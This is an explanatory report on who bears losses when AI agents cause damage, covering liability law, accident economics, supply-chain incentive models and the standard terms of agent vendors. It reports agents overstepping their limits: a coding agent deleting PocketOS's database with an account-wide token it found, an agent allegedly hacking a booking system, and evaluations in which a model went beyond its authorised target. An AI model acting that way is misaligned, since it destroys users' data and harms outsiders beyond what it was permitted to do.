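# Who pays when an AI agent causes damage, and how that shapes safety incentives

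## The parties, the losses and the ways a loss is passed on

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and handle purchases. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent may act before anyone has checked, so its mistakes can delete a company's records or send money to the wrong account. The loss then falls on the person who set the agent to work, one of the companies whose products took part in the action, an insurer, or a stranger who never used the agent. Who pays matters for safety as well as compensation, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them.

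### The chain behind one action

An agent's model plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a person's input. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools, such as an email account or an expenses system; and the environment, meaning the files, networks and websites the agent can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software through which a model receives information and affects things outside itself.

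Different companies often control these parts. In April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. PocketOS was the user, Cursor was the agent vendor, Anthropic was the model developer (the agent ran Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway was the cloud provider through which the agent deleted the database. Each company could have added a safeguard that the other three could not.

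The user decides what the agent is for and what it can access. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, the user's freedom to set the aim, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose the means. The agent sometimes chooses means the user would never have guessed, so most of the user's safeguards are limits set in advance. The user can give the agent passwords or access tokens that open only the systems the task needs, keep test systems separate from live ones, and back up the data separately. In Anthropic's products, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

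A deployer, a company that provides an agent to customers or other outsiders, makes these choices for other people. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes how the company Dayos sorts support tickets by how easily staff could reverse a mistake. Its agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it never handles security changes or live software releases.

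The agent vendor builds the harness and so decides the product's default behavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding agent runs by default in a sandbox, a walled-off area with no network access, and cannot edit files outside the current project unless the user allows it. The vendor also builds the confirmation steps. IMDA advises human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion or payment, and prefers controls that make an action impossible over instructions telling the model to avoid it. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and its coding agent can instead show the user a whole plan for approval before it starts.

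Only the model developer can change the model's behaviour in every product that uses it. For example, a coding agent told to "clean the folder" may run a command that erases work. OpenAI noticed that its coding models attempted destructive actions more often when they came across edits a user had made while they worked. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. Training of this general kind can have large effects, at least in developers' own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI reported on an evaluation that sets a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the finished product, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In OpenAI's broader simulation, across more than 54,000 internal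 coding tasks, Astra still drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Developers also cannot test for every risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some risks arise only once somebody combines a model with particular tools in a particular environment.

The cloud or tool provider runs the system that the agent acts on. It can delay deletions, keep backups out of the agent's reach and issue tokens that give access to only one project. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, posted on Railway's blog after the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab explains that customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the company's website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API. It already offered tokens limited to one project, but the steps for creating a token did not make that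 option obvious, and the agent found a token that gave access to the whole account. PocketOS could have stored a narrower token, but neither it nor Anthropic could have added the delay.

Outsiders can do almost nothing to protect themselves from damage caused by an agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user in Australia asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. That person had no contract with the agent's makers and no way to change the agent's settings.

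Knowledge of the risks, like control, is divided among the parties. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, as Reed and colleagues observe. Users know their own business but may never hear about those weaknesses. The companies in between are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Commercial secrecy keeps some warnings from reaching the companies and users further down the chain. Other risks come from how two components interact, so nobody knows about them until the agent is running.

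Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a rough formula that helps in comparing these safeguards:

Expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is the value at risk in the affected system. Action authority is the range of things the agent may change without a human, and propagation is the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The formula is conceptual and nobody has fitted it to data. But if the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, so it makes sense to spend money on whichever is cheapest to halve. Safety training lowers the formula's first factor. Narrow credentials lower action authority, and they work even if the model is no more reliable.

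### Kinds of loss

A first-party loss is damage to the user's or policyholder's own data, money or business. A third-party loss is damage to someone else, who may claim compensation. One action can cause both. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that hurt PocketOS and its car-rental customers. The disruption to PocketOS's own operations was a first-party loss, while the disruption to the car-rental firms was a third-party loss for which they might seek payment. Those firms could complain to PocketOS as their supplier, whereas the person bumped from the fitness class had at most a contract with the gym.

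Contracts, courts and insurers also treat physical harm differently from purely financial loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to a physical thing. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England readily hear a negligence claim from a stranger whom a careless company has injured, but they are much more reluctant when the stranger has only lost income. Ordinary business liability policies likewise mainly cover bodily injury and property damage. Most of what a coding or purchasing agent can break is digital, so its victims are usually in the weaker position. Deleted data is hard to classify because whether data counts as property depends on the legal system and the wording of the policy.

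### Four ways to move a loss

The victim bears a loss unless someone else covers it. If a freelancer's agent erases a week of her work, she bears that loss, whoever was at fault, until a company compensates her, an insurer pays or a court orders someone to pay. Recovering a loss can mean paying lawyers and investigators, so victims bear many small losses themselves even when the law is on their side.

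Contracts move losses between parties who have dealt with each other. A liability cap limits the total one party can owe another. If a vendor caps its liability at a year's fees, a customer who pays $240 a year and loses $50,000 worth of data can recover at most $240, unless the law overrides the cap. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs from specified claims. For example, a vendor might promise to cover a customer's legal costs if a stranger sues the customer over the vendor's product. IMDA advises organisations to settle such obligations with their suppliers, and to reconsider using an agent where gaps remain. But Darapaneni and colleagues note that a contract between deployer and model provider doesn't help the person harmed.

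Losses can also be passed on less formally, through refunds and prices. A vendor with no legal duty to do so may refund a fee, grant credits or restore data for free because it wants to keep the customer, though a refunded fee can be a small fraction of the damage. A company that expects to pay for accidents may also spread part of the cost across its customers by charging more, which economists call pass-through.

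Liability law lets a court move a loss between people who never made a bargain. In *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the parties to a contract more or less fix their liabilities by agreement, whereas liability for a tort, a civil wrong, does not depend on the wrongdoer's earlier consent. Under negligence, a person pays only for failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person pays without any proof of carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) gives driving and blasting with dynamite as the standard examples. A driver who injures someone despite taking reasonable care owes nothing, while an equally careful blaster has to pay. Under both rules, the victim must connect the harm to the defendant's conduct, which is harder when several companies contributed to one action. Axios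 reports that a core dispute is which rule should apply to companies whose AI agents cause harm.

Insurance passes a loss to an insurer in exchange for premiums. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and third-party insurance covers claims that others bring against the policyholder. According to *Cyber Insurance*, a guide for small businesses from the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, first-party cover typically includes recovering lost data and replacing income lost in an interruption, while third-party cover includes settlements, judgments and litigation costs. A business with only one kind of cover may be uninsured for some of the losses from an accident. After paying, an insurer can often seek to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may pass the loss on again.

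### Who pays and who could have prevented it

The evidence needs to show who bears the loss in the end and whether that party could have prevented it for less than the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Charging a party that could have done nothing may compensate the victim but does little to improve safety. Darapaneni and colleagues, who draw on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, worry more about the opposite failure, in which a party able to reduce the harm spends too little on doing so because it has nothing at stake. They give the example of a human supervisor who faces liability for approving an agent's last step, while the designer of the faulty component that caused the error faces none.

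A fair way to allocate losses may not be the one that prevents the most accidents. Under corrective justice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, whoever wrongfully causes a loss has a duty to repair it. On the economic view, the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, which can mean charging a party that did nothing wrong. Suppose a user leaves an all-purpose access token where an agent can read it, and the agent uses the token to erase a client's records. Most people would blame the user. But the cloud provider might be able to prevent such losses for thousands of customers with one change to its delete command, and making it pay would give it a strong reason to make that change. The provider could fairly object that it was paying for someone else's carelessness, and could add that customers who know it will pay have less reason to look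 after their tokens.

Proposals for dividing responsibility differ partly because they weigh these aims differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, so that liability for a failure in one layer can go to whoever controls that layer. This works less well when a failure comes from several layers together. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulated businesses, would keep the user primarily responsible and assign other parties a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria can conflict, since the company that contributed most to an accident may not be the one that could have prevented it most cheaply. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility.

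No single kind of evidence is enough to answer both questions. Economic models show how a rule changes incentives if their assumptions hold. Contracts, statutes, judgments and insurance policies set out who legally owes what, and prices and refund terms show what companies offer beyond that. Incident reports are better evidence of who actually paid, though they cover only incidents that became public. Experiments can isolate how people respond to liability, but in an artificial setting, while surveys record what people say they do. The best evidence of what companies did after the rules changed comes from older industries, and its value depends on how closely those industries resemble the AI agent industry.

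## Economic theory: when liability leads to more spending on safeguards

Safeguards cost money, and past some point an extra one costs more than the harm it prevents. The economic theory of accident law asks which liability rules lead people to spend up to that point and no further. Judge Learned Hand gave the theory its best-known early formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. He reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. The barge's owner failed this test because keeping an attendant aboard that day would have cost less than the expected loss (Feldman and Frost, *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, 1998).

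### The accident model

Legal scholars, notably Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, developed this reasoning informally in the early 1970s, and Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, turned it into a formal model. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the simplest version. Let x be the amount a potential injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if an accident happens. The total cost to society is

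x + p(x)h

Each extra dollar spent on care lowers the probability of harm by less than the dollar before it. The best level of care, x*, is reached when the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability the injurer pays h after every accident, so its costs are x + p(x)h, the same as society's, and it chooses x*. Negligence also leads the injurer to choose x* if courts set the standard of due care there. An injurer that spends less than x* has to pay for the accidents it causes, and one that spends more gains nothing. Shavell credits Brown with proving both results.

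Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to determine x* and find out what the injurer did. If courts cannot observe some kind of precaution, they leave it out of the standard of due care, and then negligence gives nobody a reason to take it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) mentions research into safety technology as an example. A court can easily establish whether a coding agent asked for confirmation before deleting a database, but it would struggle to judge whether the developer had done enough research on destructive commands two years earlier. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to take both precautions.

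The analysis so far assumes that only the injurer can prevent the accident. Calabresi's early work used the idea of a "least-cost avoider", the party that could avoid the accident most cheaply, and people still often use it to argue about who should pay. As Shavell points out, the idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. Feldman and Frost make the same assumption in their model and show that the wrong party may still take the precaution. Suppose an accident has an expected cost of $100, and the defendant could prevent it for $30 or the victim for $25. A court that applies Hand's test only to the defendant will find it negligent if it takes no precaution, since $30 is less than $100. The defendant therefore spends $30 and the victim, relying on this, spends nothing, so prevention costs $5 more than necessary.

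Often, though, each party's safeguard lowers the risk without removing it, and both are worth having. Liability rules then need to give both parties a reason to act. Strict liability alone fails because a victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to be careful. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims who did not take due care bear their own losses. Brown showed that, if courts set the standards correctly, both sides take the best level of care under either negligence or strict liability with this defence.

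### A worked example

Suppose a company (the user) lets a coding agent work on a database that it rents from a cloud provider. If the agent deletes the database, the user loses $200,000. The user can spend $1,000 a year to narrow the agent's credentials. The provider can spend $500 a year to delay deletions so that the user has time to reverse them.

| Safeguards in place | Yearly spending | Yearly probability of loss | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
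|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| User narrows credentials | $1,000 | 2.5% | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Provider delays deletion | $500 | 1% | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Both | $1,500 | 0.3% | $600 | $2,100 |

The provider's safeguard costs less and reduces the expected loss more, so anyone looking for the least-cost avoider would pick the provider. But the total cost is lowest with both safeguards, because once the delay is in place, narrower credentials cost $1,000 and still cut the expected loss by $1,400, from $2,000 to $600.

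We assume for now that the two companies don't negotiate over safeguards. If the user bears all losses, the provider gains nothing from the delay and doesn't build it, even though it is the better safeguard. The user narrows its credentials because that lowers its expected costs from $10,000 to $6,000. Society pays $3,900 more than it needs to.

Under strict provider liability without a defence, the provider takes precautions instead of the user. The user expects the provider to cover any loss, so it leaves the agent's credentials as they are. The provider expects to pay $10,000 a year without the delay and $2,500 with it, including the cost of the delay, so it builds the delay. The total cost is $2,500.

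If the provider also has a defence of user carelessness, a user with broad credentials has no claim. With the delay in place, a careless user would face an expected loss of $2,000, whereas a careful one would spend $1,000 and could claim for any remaining loss. The user therefore narrows its credentials. When the user is careful, the provider expects to pay out $5,000 without the delay, compared with a cost of $1,100 with it, so it builds the delay. The total falls to $2,100. A negligence rule that required the provider to delay deletions would have the same result, except that the user would bear the remaining $600.

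A liability cap can leave the provider with little financial incentive to add the delay. Suppose the provider is strictly liable but its contract limits what it owes to $100 per deletion. The user stands to lose the other $199,900, so it narrows its credentials. With the user taking this precaution, the provider's expected liability is $2.50 a year without the delay and $0.30 with it. Spending $500 on the delay would therefore reduce the provider's expected liability by only $2.20 a year.

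| Rule | User narrows credentials? | Provider delays deletion? | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User bears all losses | Yes | No | $6,000 |
| Strict provider liability, no defence | No | Yes | $2,500 |
| Strict provider liability, with defence | Yes | Yes | $2,100 |
| Provider negligence | Yes | Yes | $2,100 |
| Strict provider liability, $100 cap | Yes | No | $6,000 |

A higher cap leads to the best outcome if it is between about $22,700 and $57,100. The delay lowers the probability of a deletion by 2.2 percentage points when the user is careful, so the provider will build it once the cap exceeds the lower figure. As long as the cap stays below the upper figure, the user has enough at stake to narrow the agent's credentials, even if the user's carelessness gives the provider no defence. This result depends on each safeguard being a single yes-or-no step. Where care comes in degrees,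 two parties that each bear only part of a loss will each tend to take less care than is best.

The example also assumes that both companies know every figure in the tables, that courts make no mistakes and that lawsuits are free. The last assumption makes liability look more effective than it would be in practice. A user who has lost $200,000 will probably hire a lawyer, but one who has lost $2,000 probably won't, so a provider whose customers suffer only small losses may have little to fear even from a strict rule without a cap.

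Liability affects how much people use a product as well as how careful they are. Even with both safeguards, each database carries $600 a year in expected losses. Shavell (1980) uses taxis to illustrate the effect of such remaining losses. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still sometimes hit, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover that cost. If agents mainly harm outsiders, negligence will likewise make them too cheap, and users will run them on tasks that aren't worth the risk.

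When the user is the victim, holding the manufacturer liable can lead the user to use the product too much. In Shavell's example, the manufacturer of a power mower pays for every accident that happens to a careful owner, so the owner has no financial reason to mow less often. Under the same rule, a careful user who runs an AI agent on a live database a hundred times a day would have no financial reason to cut back, even if ten runs would do. Shavell proved that when both sides can change how often they act, no liability rule based only on the harm and the parties' care leads both to choose well. In theory, lawmakers can solve this by adding another measure, such as a tax on the risky activity.

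### Injurers who cannot pay in full

A company with too little money to pay for the harm it might cause responds to liability much as a company with capped liability does. Dari Mattiacci (2003) treats the two as versions of one problem, in which either limited assets or the law limits what the injurer can lose. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a party that has $30,000 in assets and might cause $100,000 of harm. It will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000, because that is all it can lose.

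Such a party spends too little on care and may also take up activities that it should have avoided. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant only because most of the billions in losses the plant could cause would fall on other people. A small agent vendor that offers to manage large companies' payments might be in a similar position.

Shavell finds that negligence motivates care at lower asset levels than strict liability does. Under strict liability, care lowers the probability of having to pay, but under negligence it removes the liability altogether, so the same care protects the injurer more. In the cloud provider example with a careful user, the provider needs about $22,700 at stake under strict liability before the delay is worth its $500 cost. Under negligence, $20,000 is enough, because the delay removes the whole 2.5% chance of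 losing its assets. This ranking depends on Shavell's assumption that care is an effort that doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, concludes that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. Most safeguards for AI agents cost money, so Shavell's ranking may not apply to agent vendors.

Voluntary insurance may not solve the problem, because the party with $30,000 may sensibly decide not to buy it. If it buys full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of its premium pays for losses that it would otherwise have left to the victim. A law could make cover compulsory, so that the company would pay for the whole expected harm through its premium. But Shavell shows that the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can check for safeguards. An insurer that can check will charge less to companies that have them. Otherwise,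 a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, and may be more dangerous than it was without insurance.

The other remedies also have drawbacks. A minimum asset requirement would keep out companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause, including some that could easily afford the expected harm. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An operator willing to pay the expected losses ought to be allowed to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement might shut that operator out. Regulators can also require particular safeguards directly, if they know which ones are worthwhile.

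Courts or legislators can also extend liability to a richer party connected with the injurer, as they do when they hold employers liable for harm their employees cause. This reduces risk if the richer party can control what the injurer does. A large model developer could afford to pay for an accident that would bankrupt a start-up built on its model. Whether holding the developer liable would make the start-up's product safer depends on how much the developer can see and influence. It can set conditions for access to the model, but it may know little about which credentials the start-up requests from its customers.

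### Bargaining instead of liability

An old objection to these arguments is that the parties can fix the problem themselves. In the earlier example, where the user narrows its credentials and bears its own losses, the provider's delay would cut the user's expected loss from $5,000 to $600. An informed user would therefore pay up to $4,400 for a feature that costs the provider $500, and both companies would gain at any price between those two amounts. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), by the economist Ronald Coase, is the classic statement of this argument. Feldman and Frost's model rules out such payments, but they accept that the payments would guarantee an efficient outcome under any liability rule.

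The Coase argument also implies that it matters less who pays first. Under strict liability with a defence, the provider expects to spend $1,100 a year on each customer, $500 for the delay and $600 in compensation. In a competitive market it passes this on in its prices. The user also spends $1,000 on credentials, so its total cost is $2,100 a year. If the user bears its own losses instead, it spends $500 on the delay and $1,000 on credentials and expects to lose $600, which again comes to $2,100. Because providers pass on the cost of liability, some people regard it as compulsory insurance bundled with the product, which suits some customers badly. A hobbyist whose data is worth $2,000 has little use for cover priced for businesses with $200,000 at risk.

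Gabison and Xian (2025) apply both lines of thought to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. The least-cost-avoider argument supports holding the companies that provide agents liable, since users may be unable to recognise or fix a defect. But those companies cannot foresee every use of their products and will resist taking on a risk they cannot measure. Gabison and Xian therefore see a case for letting the parties divide liability by contract, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable when there is no contract.

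A contract can only do this well if the customer knows what it is buying. Shavell's 1980 paper uses restaurants to show why. If diners knew the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant, they would avoid the dirty ones, and the market would produce clean kitchens without any liability. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more, because customers cannot tell it apart from the others. It loses money, so every kitchen stays dirty, even though diners eat out less because of the risk. Either liability rule would solve this problem. If diners also misjudge the average risk, only strict liability works fully, since diners who expect compensation don't need to know the risk.

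Cloud customers are often closer to the diners who know only the average. Few of them would have thought to ask whether Railway's window for undoing deletions covered its API. In the example, if a provider adds the delay and raises its price by $500, most buyers see only the higher price. Shavell notes that customers who know they cannot judge the risk may insist on a guarantee instead. A provider that promises to cover losses makes itself strictly liable, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Customers can also compare promises more easily than the technology behind them.

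Most software comes with standard terms that the buyer can accept or refuse, so few customers can insist on changes. If enough customers compared and understood the terms, a provider would still include the delay in its ordinary product to win their business. But understanding the terms takes time and possibly legal fees, and the gain from a better bargain in the example is $3,900 a year, which a negotiation between two companies' lawyers could easily use up. Customers also face a free-rider problem, because once a provider has built a delay for one customer, it can offer the same delay to everyone at little extra cost. Each customer would therefore prefer that somebody else paid for the development.

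The argument is even weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose that $190,000 of the $200,000 loss falls on people who have no contract with either company and no legal claim. The user would then lose only $10,000 in an accident. Narrower credentials would save it $250 a year and cost $1,000, and the delay would save it $400 a year and cost $500. Even a perfectly informed user would buy neither, so the total expected loss would stay at $10,000 a year, of which outsiders would bear $9,500. The outsiders would pay for the delay if they could, but they don't know who they are until the accident happens.

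*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds the same gap in a model with three parties: a user, the company that supplies an agent, and a platform on which the user has an account. If users have a right to let any agent operate their accounts, the supplier spends too little on safety because part of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. If the platform can instead ban agents whenever it likes, the user and the supplier hold back on useful investments, including in compliance, because the platform could shut them out after they had spent the money. Zhang and Xu propose a protected right of access for agents that meet a verifiable safety standard. Their simulations illustrate how this could reduce both problems but are not estimates of any real dispute.

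### A model of the AI supply chain

A model developer usually sells to businesses that compete for customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that supplies several such firms. The running example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version of the analysis, only the firms face fines or reputational damage after an accident. The developer still has an indirect interest in safety, because firms will pay more for a safer model.

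Events happen in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, n, which Tsoy measures as the amount of data used for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training, k, to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets prices.

Everyone foresees the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

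a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost that would remain even with perfect safety training, and N is the total amount of useful safety training. The second term is the part of the cost that training can reduce, and β sets how fast it falls as N grows. If β is 1, doubling N halves this term. The developer's general data helps less with a particular firm's task than the firm's own data does, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for this. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples help as much as 100 of the firm's own.

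At the third step, a firm adds training until one more example costs as much as it saves. Let λ be the cost of an example and A the amount by which a firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. The firm's target for total training is then k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), and it makes up whatever the developer has not supplied:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose the safety target is 1,000. If the developer contributes 400, each firm adds 600. If the developer raises its contribution to 700, each firm cuts its own to 300 and the total stays at 1,000. The model becomes safer only when the developer contributes more than 1,000, and by then the firms add nothing. Extra effort by the developer therefore reduces the firms' spending but never lowers total safety.

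The developer may still do too little safety training. The training helps every firm at once, but the developer pays for it before negotiating fees, and each negotiation gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose a developer gets half of the gains from each deal, charges each firm a lump sum on top of running costs, and faces a ρ of 0.5. By Tsoy's formulas, it collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms are still adding their own. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they negotiate separately. Total safety does not suffer in this case, because the firms top up to their target, but each firm pays for work that the developer could have done once for all of them. If the firms have stopped adding training, the developer's underinvestment does make the model less safe.

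Competing firms have the opposite tendency. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Some of its gain comes at their expense, so together the firms spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit. With five firms, β equal to 1, and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than the level that maximises industry profit. That is still about 3% below the level that Tsoy calculates would maximise market welfare, which also counts the benefit consumers get from buying the product. With more firms or closer substitutes, firms can exceed the welfare-maximising level, although stiffer competition also reduces profits, which can lower safety spending.

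The way the developer charges also affects how much it invests in safety. Tsoy compares a fee per token, the unit of text that a model processes, with what the paper calls a subscription, where a firm pays the running cost of its usage plus a lump sum. A per-token fee makes every extra sale more expensive for the firm, so it sells less and competes less effectively with its rivals, which leaves less profit for the developer to share. The developer therefore earns more under the subscription and invests more in safety. With the same five firms and a ρ of 0.5, it invests about 36% more if the firms are still adding their own training. This result is only weak evidence about a flat monthly price for unlimited use, since Tsoy's subscribers still pay for each use at cost.

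An appendix covers the case where the developer is liable too. Tsoy considers only per-token fees here and lets each firm and the developer bargain over the firm's safety training together with the fee, because a liable developer will want its customers to be careful. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, neither safety spending nor anyone's profit changes, because the developer charges higher fees. This is the Coase argument again, and it depends on similar conditions. Firms must know how safe the model is and negotiate their own fees, and a small business that clicks to accept standard terms does neither of these.

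Increasing total liability has two opposing effects. It makes preventing each accident worth more to the business, which encourages safety training. It also makes the business pay for accidents that training can't prevent, which shrinks the business and the money available for safety. The outcome depends on the product of the two changes. If new liability raised the preventable cost by 10% but cut the profit margin on each sale by 20%, safety spending would fall, because 1.1 × 0.8 is less than 1. If training could prevent nearly all the accidents, the margin would hardly change and spending would rise. On this view, a legislator who wanted liability to improve safety would aim it at accidents that somebody knows how to prevent.

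Tsoy also finds that a minimum safety standard, whether for the developer or for the firms, never reduces the total amount of safety training, though a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market or put firms off using AI. By contrast, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, uses a model with one developer and one firm and finds that weak regulation can lead to less investment in safety than no regulation. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari use a simpler cost function and do not model competition and bargaining directly. There is no strong reason to think that either model describes the real market, so the disagreement mainly shows that the effect of a weak rule can depend on details nobody has measured.

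Tsoy's most reassuring finding is that firms make up for a developer that does too little safety work, but it assumes that one party's work can replace another's. That is plausible for training a chatbot not to give legal advice, but much less so for coding agents. If the cloud provider leaves out the delay on deletions, nobody further down the chain can add it.

Tsoy's model leaves out users' own carelessness, and its main version counts only what accidents cost the firms, not the direct harm to consumers. When a second appendix adds that harm, the best level of safety spending does not always rise, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so people buy more of them, and each sale carries some remaining risk. The model also excludes catastrophes and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training. The basic accident model can include a catastrophe, since h can be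 any size, but liability cannot make a company lose more than it has. By Shavell's reasoning, a developer worth $10 billion whose model might cause $1 trillion of damage would take into account only a hundredth of the harm.

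## What the contracts say

A company's contracts usually limit what it has to pay long before it runs out of assets. Companies that provide AI agents publish standard terms that customers accept by signing up. Two studies compared such terms in 2026, and both found that they leave most of the responsibility with the user.

### Two studies of standard terms

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines 14 documents that govern nine coding tools, among them Cursor, Replit, GitHub Copilot and products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses into ownership, responsibility and liability, use of customers' data, and delegation to automated systems. Usually, the company gave the user whatever rights it had in the code its tool produced, and made the user responsible for checking that the code was correct and lawful.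 Replit's terms of August 2025 go further and require users to cover any loss the company suffers because of their use of the platform. Cursor's terms of January 2026 also go further, requiring users to defend the company against claims that arise from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or content they submit.

These terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, even when the agent took many steps alone. Treude considers this coherent when a programmer supervises the tool closely, but less clearly adequate as agents act with less supervision. A programmer can read a suggested line of code before accepting it, while a user whose agent runs twenty commands in a row may see only the result.

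The sample is small and uneven. For Amazon's coding tool, it includes only a service level agreement from 2023, so the study is better evidence of a common pattern than of which company offers customers the best terms. Treude also notes that these obligations rarely appear in the product itself. Users who don't know they bear the losses have less reason to guard against them.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines six chat services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) from the perspective of a consumer in the European Union, using 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two annotators answered 59 questions for each service. In 57 cases only one annotator had recorded a piece of information, and in 29 the two had recorded different information. They settled these cases with a colleague who had experience of legal terms.

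All six services made users liable for what they typed in and what the service produced, and none accepted liability for its outputs. None promised any level of accuracy or performance, even to paying customers. Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot carry out these responsibilities. An output depends on the model and the company's hidden instructions as well as the user's request, and every service except Google's prohibited users from reverse engineering the system. None of the terms explained how to prevent a bad output, so users could only reword their requests and try again.

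This argument applies only partly to agents. Someone who runs a coding agent can choose its credentials and keep backups, so they have more control over the damage than a chat user has over a false answer. But they have no more control than a chat user over the model's tendency to run destructive commands.

### Five contracts side by side

Some newer terms explicitly address agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), in the version of 13 November, cover "dots and related agentic features". Users are responsible for these agents' actions and payments, and must set suitable limits, review what the agents do and promptly report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these duties as new on 30 September 2026. Cloud providers are making similar changes. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* announces new wording on shared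 responsibility when an AI tool acts on a customer's account, whether the tool is Vercel's own or one the customer has connected.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", a separate term for things the service does on the user's behalf, such as changing software. They warn that actions may not work as the user intended, and tell users not to rely on an action without checking it independently. Checking a deletion afterwards doesn't bring the data back, so this advice helps only if the product asks before it acts.

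The table lists these consumer terms beside four business contracts: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a services agreement from OpenAI, Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026). Cognition sells the coding agent Devin. The date of Anthropic's business terms comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

| | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, business | Cognition, enterprise | Railway, enterprise |
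|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 8 October 2025 | 17 June 2025 | May 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 29 January 2026 |
| Promise of quality | None | None | Service will match its documentation | None | No knowingly harmful code |
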